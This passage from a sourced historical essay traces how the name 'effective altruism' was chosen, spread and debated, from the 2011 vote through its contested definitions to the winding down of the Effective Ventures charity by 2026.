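The group did not choose "Centre for Effective Altruism" as a name for the public. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that they intended the Centre "not to have a public presence at all". Outsiders would deal with Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. He had also thought effective altruism "too abstract an idea for it to really catch on", and had disagreed about this with Mark Lee and Geoff Anders of Leverage Research. "Time proved them correct", he added. MacAskill had pushed for the phrase himself, so he gained nothing by admitting that he had misjudged its prospects, and the admission is easier to believe for that reason. (Anders isn't among the seventeen voters, which may explain why MacAskill wrote of "the Leverage folks" in the plural.)

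The directors wanted the ballot to give them both a name for the charity's paperwork and a word that people would use for a kind of person. They probably expected "effective altruist" to be useful among people they already knew, but they don't seem to have expected a whole movement to take its name from the charity.

### From the vote to the TED talk

The group incorporated the charity as a company in February 2012. The Charity Commission registered it on 20 November, according to the regulator's *Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, and by then the phrase was already in public use. 80,000 Hours, which Todd was running, published a page about effective altruism on 5 March 2012, exactly three months after the vote if MacAskill's first date is right. He remembers it as the go-to page on the subject for quite a while.

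A week later, on 12 March, Kaufman asked his readers in *A Name for a Movement?* what to call the movement. He wanted a name that would fit into "the X movement" or "an X discussion". "Effective altruism" had reached him within about three months of the vote and was one of his eight candidates, but he was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". He also listed six organisations and projects that belonged to the movement. They included Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours but not the Centre, which fits the plan to keep it out of sight.

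That June, Anthis announced on Felicifia the student network he was starting with Lee. Its final name was The High Impact Network, or THINK. The commenter who is almost certainly MacAskill wrote that this name had been another of his own suggestions, and that he was pleased to see somebody use it. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours already had some student groups, but MacAskill describes THINK as promoting effective altruism specifically. Lee had predicted that the idea would catch on, and he was now helping to promote it. Neither of the names the founders tried for the network contained the phrase "effective altruism". The network faded within a couple of years as the student groups became more independent.

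In November 2012 Ruairí Donnelly set up a Facebook group called "Effective Altruists". Anthis lists Donnelly among Felicifia's users, so this is probably the same Ruairi who had wanted an openly utilitarian charity a year earlier. If so, he had since accepted a broader label. Anthis, who helped moderate the group for several years, recalls that Felicifia's discussions largely moved to Facebook and similar sites in 2012, and that the group had become the main place for online discussion by about 2014. The group may have done more to establish the name than the 80,000 Hours page did, because joining it meant joining the "Effective Altruists", while people could read the page without calling themselves anything.

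On 28 February 2013 Kaufman added a note to his old post saying that "The community seems to have standardized on 'Effective Altruism'." This is the best evidence for when the name was settled, because Kaufman had favoured other names and was recording what he saw at the time. MacAskill wrote from memory one year later, and Anthis nine years later.

The note also limits how much we can credit Peter Singer's TED talk, "The Why and How of Effective Altruism", for the name's adoption. MacAskill thinks the talk "really solidified the term", and Anthis thinks the four early circles fully came together under the name at that point. MacAskill says TED filmed the talk in March 2013 and Anthis dates it to February, but the video only went online in May, more than two months after Kaufman's note. Most of the people Kaufman was describing can't have picked up the name from the talk. More likely, Singer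 used the name because the community already did, and the talk then brought it to a much larger audience.

MacAskill recalls that GiveWell used "rational altruism", the name Hutchinson had preferred, for some time after the vote. In August 2013 GiveWell published a post titled *Effective altruism*, in which it said it was "proud to be part of the nascent 'effective altruist' movement" and referred readers to Singer's talk. GiveWell was older than both Oxford groups and had taken no part in the vote, so once it used the phrase for itself, "effective altruism" no longer referred only to the Oxford groups' work.

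### A name without a definition

The voters had chosen the words "effective altruism" without agreeing on what they meant. MacAskill confirms in his 2019 chapter that no official definition came with the name, so people supplied their own. For GiveWell, it meant trying to do "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour". MacAskill quotes this definition and four others. Three of the five are about "doing good" and two are about "helping" or "benefiting" others, which is not obviously the same thing. Only Singer's makes a moral demand, that "we should do the most good we can", while the others describe something people do or a field they work in.

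The name became part of an argument under GiveWell's post. A reader called Brad complained that effective altruists asked how much good a donor could do rather than what the poorest people most needed. He had read that malnutrition killed more people than AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis combined, but GiveWell couldn't recommend a nutrition charity because it lacked data on whether any worked. Kaufman replied that if Brad knew of a way to do more good, he should tell effective altruists "you could be more effective in your altruism" instead of objecting that "effective altruism focuses on the wrong things". Holden Karnofsky agreed with Kaufman.

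Kaufman's reply is correct if "effective altruism" is taken literally. Anyone who finds a better way to do good has then found a more effective form of altruism, so no discovery about charities could count against the idea. But Brad was talking about a group of people and where their money went, which they could be wrong about. Because the movement and the ideal had the same name, people could easily answer a criticism of one by defending the other.

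MacAskill tried to settle what "effective altruism" means. He led the work on the Centre's own definition, which refers to benefiting others, and in his chapter he gives a stricter, two-part version for philosophers. The first part is the intellectual project of finding out, through evidence and careful reasoning, how a fixed amount of resources can do the most good. MacAskill tentatively understands "the good" "in impartial welfarist terms". The second part is the practical project of acting on the findings.

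"Welfarist" means that the good consists in how well individuals' lives go. MacAskill defines "impartial" to mean that two possible worlds with the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be paired one-to-one with people in the other who are exactly as well off. For example, if Ann has a good life and Ben a bad one, a world in which they swap levels of wellbeing is equally good. "Tentatively" marks this as a working assumption. MacAskill would change the definition if effective altruists became convinced that the best way to do good might involve promoting something other than wellbeing.

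He treats defining "effective altruism" as designing a concept rather than discovering what effective altruism really is. Scientists look for general truths, and engineers use those truths to build things. Moral philosophers mostly do the equivalent of science, he argues, but they can also design concepts that would improve the world if people took them up. He therefore thinks a definition should match what people who go by the name actually do and what the movement's leaders understand by it, and should also be as useful to the public as possible. To be useful, the concept has to be broad enough for people with different moral views and definite enough to change what they do.

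These aims conflict. If the definition allows any view of the good, a white supremacist who pursues racist ends efficiently would count as an effective altruist. Restricting it to one view, such as that pleasure is the sole good, would remove most of the breadth and exclude many existing members. MacAskill's compromise is impartial welfarism. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5% wanted the definition to include it and 25% did not.

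Treating the definition as engineering makes it less useful for answering critics. MacAskill uses it to correct critics such as those who call effective altruism a rebranding of utilitarianism. His definition does differ from utilitarianism, since it imposes no duty to sacrifice, doesn't allow every means of doing good, and leaves room for values besides wellbeing. But he designed it partly so that people who reject utilitarianism could accept it, so the differences don't show how utilitarian the movement is. Judging that requires evidence about the members, such as a 2017 survey MacAskill cites in a footnote, in which 52.8% of respondents said they leaned towards utilitarianism.

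### Where the words mislead

The definition fits "effective" better than it fits "altruism". Singer had to explain away the word's association with self-sacrifice, and MacAskill's definition requires no sacrifice. Effective altruists try to get the most from whatever they have set aside for doing good, and the definition doesn't specify how much that should be. Someone who gives £50 a year to an outstanding charity after careful research is therefore practising effective altruism, while someone who gives away half their income on impulse is not, though most people would call the second donor the greater altruist.

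MacAskill left sacrifice out of the definition on purpose. In the 2015 survey, 80% of leaders opposed including it and 12.5% were in favour. Giving What We Can had also found that its pledge persuaded more people when presented as an opportunity than as an obligation. But in the 2017 survey of the wider membership, 56.5% of 1,843 respondents saw effective altruism more as an obligation or moral duty, and 37.7% saw it more as an opportunity. These figures are rough, because anyone could answer the survey and it didn't offer "both", the most popular answer in 2015. They still suggest that many members felt an obligation that the definition leaves out.

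A LessWrong post, *‘Effective Altruism’ as utilitarian equivocation*, makes a different complaint about the same word. It argues that altruism is only part of ethics, since truth, justice, beauty and loyalty are good too. Its author, who identified as an effective altruist, had once suggested to one of the Centre's leaders a charity that would promote promise-keeping. The leader apparently thought it enough to reply that such a charity wouldn't produce happiness efficiently, so it wasn't effective altruism and was therefore inferior. The conclusion doesn't follow. If "effective altruism" means promoting welfare, something outside it could still be the best thing to do. If it means doing the most good of every kind, a charity can fail to promote happiness and still count as effective altruism. The argument works only on the unstated assumption that welfare is all that matters.

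The first person to reply in the comments writes that effective altruism "is not trying to be the whole of morality". Promoting justice efficiently might be just as worthwhile, in the commenter's view, but it is "effective justice". The commenter adds that some prominent effective altruists reject utilitarianism, citing Andreas Mogensen, one of the seventeen voters, as someone who believes in a rights-based morality.

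This answers the charge that the movement is utilitarian by definition, but does less to address the slip in reasoning. It also concedes the author's point, because on this reading, saying "that isn't effective altruism" about a charity doesn't criticize it. The author then asked why the movement's website listed fairness and justice among its goals, and the commenter admitted that "effective altruism" was "a vague term". The definitions MacAskill later collected have the same ambiguity between doing good and helping others. His own definition is better because it openly states the welfarist assumption, which is the minimum the author had asked for.

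The trouble gets worse when the name describes a person. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Helen Toner points out that most "-isms" answer a question. Feminists, for example, are people who hold that men and women should be equal. Effective altruism is instead a question, "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?", so no answer makes someone an effective altruist. And because the name joins a common adjective to a common noun, changing "-ism" to "-ist" produces "not an identifier, but a truth claim". A speaker who means "I think effective altruism is important" is heard as saying "I am selfless, and good at it".

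Toner thinks this also leads people into fruitless questions, such as how much they must donate to qualify. She suggests "aspiring effective altruist" or "member of the effective altruism movement". One commenter agreed that the word was unintentionally self-aggrandising but went on using it "for lack of a better alternative", much as MacAskill's friends had once put up with "do-gooder". "Effective" is still an everyday word of praise, and newcomers will keep hearing it that way, even though names do lose their literal meaning with use, as "Methodist" has. The winning phrase works worst as a word for a kind of person, which is what MacAskill had wanted.

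Jonas Vollmer, who ran the movement's EA Funds, took up the complaint in 2021 in *some quick notes on effective altruism*. His family and friends disliked "altruist", and professionals disliked "effective". During a ballot initiative in Zurich, city officials asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective. He reported that about half the participants at a 2019 meeting of leaders, including key figures, did not call themselves effective altruists. He noted that the group had chosen the Centre's name carefully, but that the community's adoption of it "wasn't really a deliberate decision". He would have liked a name centred on ideas, perhaps "global priorities".

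Someone who had worked at the Centre's American branch replied that they had considered that name in 2015 and rejected it, partly because changing names is hard. Another commenter objected, more persuasively, that students who announce they are working out global priorities also sound arrogant, and that people whose cause is "not a priority" will be no happier than people whose cause is "not effective". Some of the offence comes from ranking good causes at all, so any accurate name would cause it. This is a fair defence of "effective" but not of "altruist", which praises the speaker's motives whether or not any causes are ranked.

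### What became of the charity

By 2022 "Centre for Effective Altruism" was the name of both a registered charity that housed many projects and one of those projects, the team that ran conferences and supported local groups. The charity gave up the name, and Companies House's *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)* filing history shows a certificate of the change dated 25 August 2022. The project kept the old name. This finally separated the legal entity from the public label, though in the opposite way to what the directors had planned.

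The project now has a high public profile. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) reports that the project's head, Zachary Robinson, was explaining the movement to journalists in November 2026, after weeks of attacks from the Trump administration and others. The phrase had become familiar enough to be used as an insult. The US Department of War declared itself for "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Peter Singer's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026).

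The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the charity after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had helped fund it, went bankrupt in November 2022. The Commission found weaknesses in the charity's governance but concluded in May 2024 that the trustees had tried to fix them at the earliest opportunity. The trustees had already decided, in November 2023, to turn every project into an independent organisation. Giving What We Can has since left. 80,000 Hours followed on 31 March 2025, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), so the charity no longer includes either of the groups the seventeen voters named it for. The Centre announced in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that it would leave too, but it was still one of the charity's projects in June 2025. Rob Gledhill, almost certainly the same person who had voted on the charity's name,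 was its chief executive for part of that year.

The trustees don't plan to take on new projects, and they expect to close the charity. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* reported in February 2026 that the expected closing date had moved from "2025 or beyond" to "2026 or beyond". The charity was still on the register after filing those accounts. Its entry, the Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, still lists Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours as examples of its current projects.
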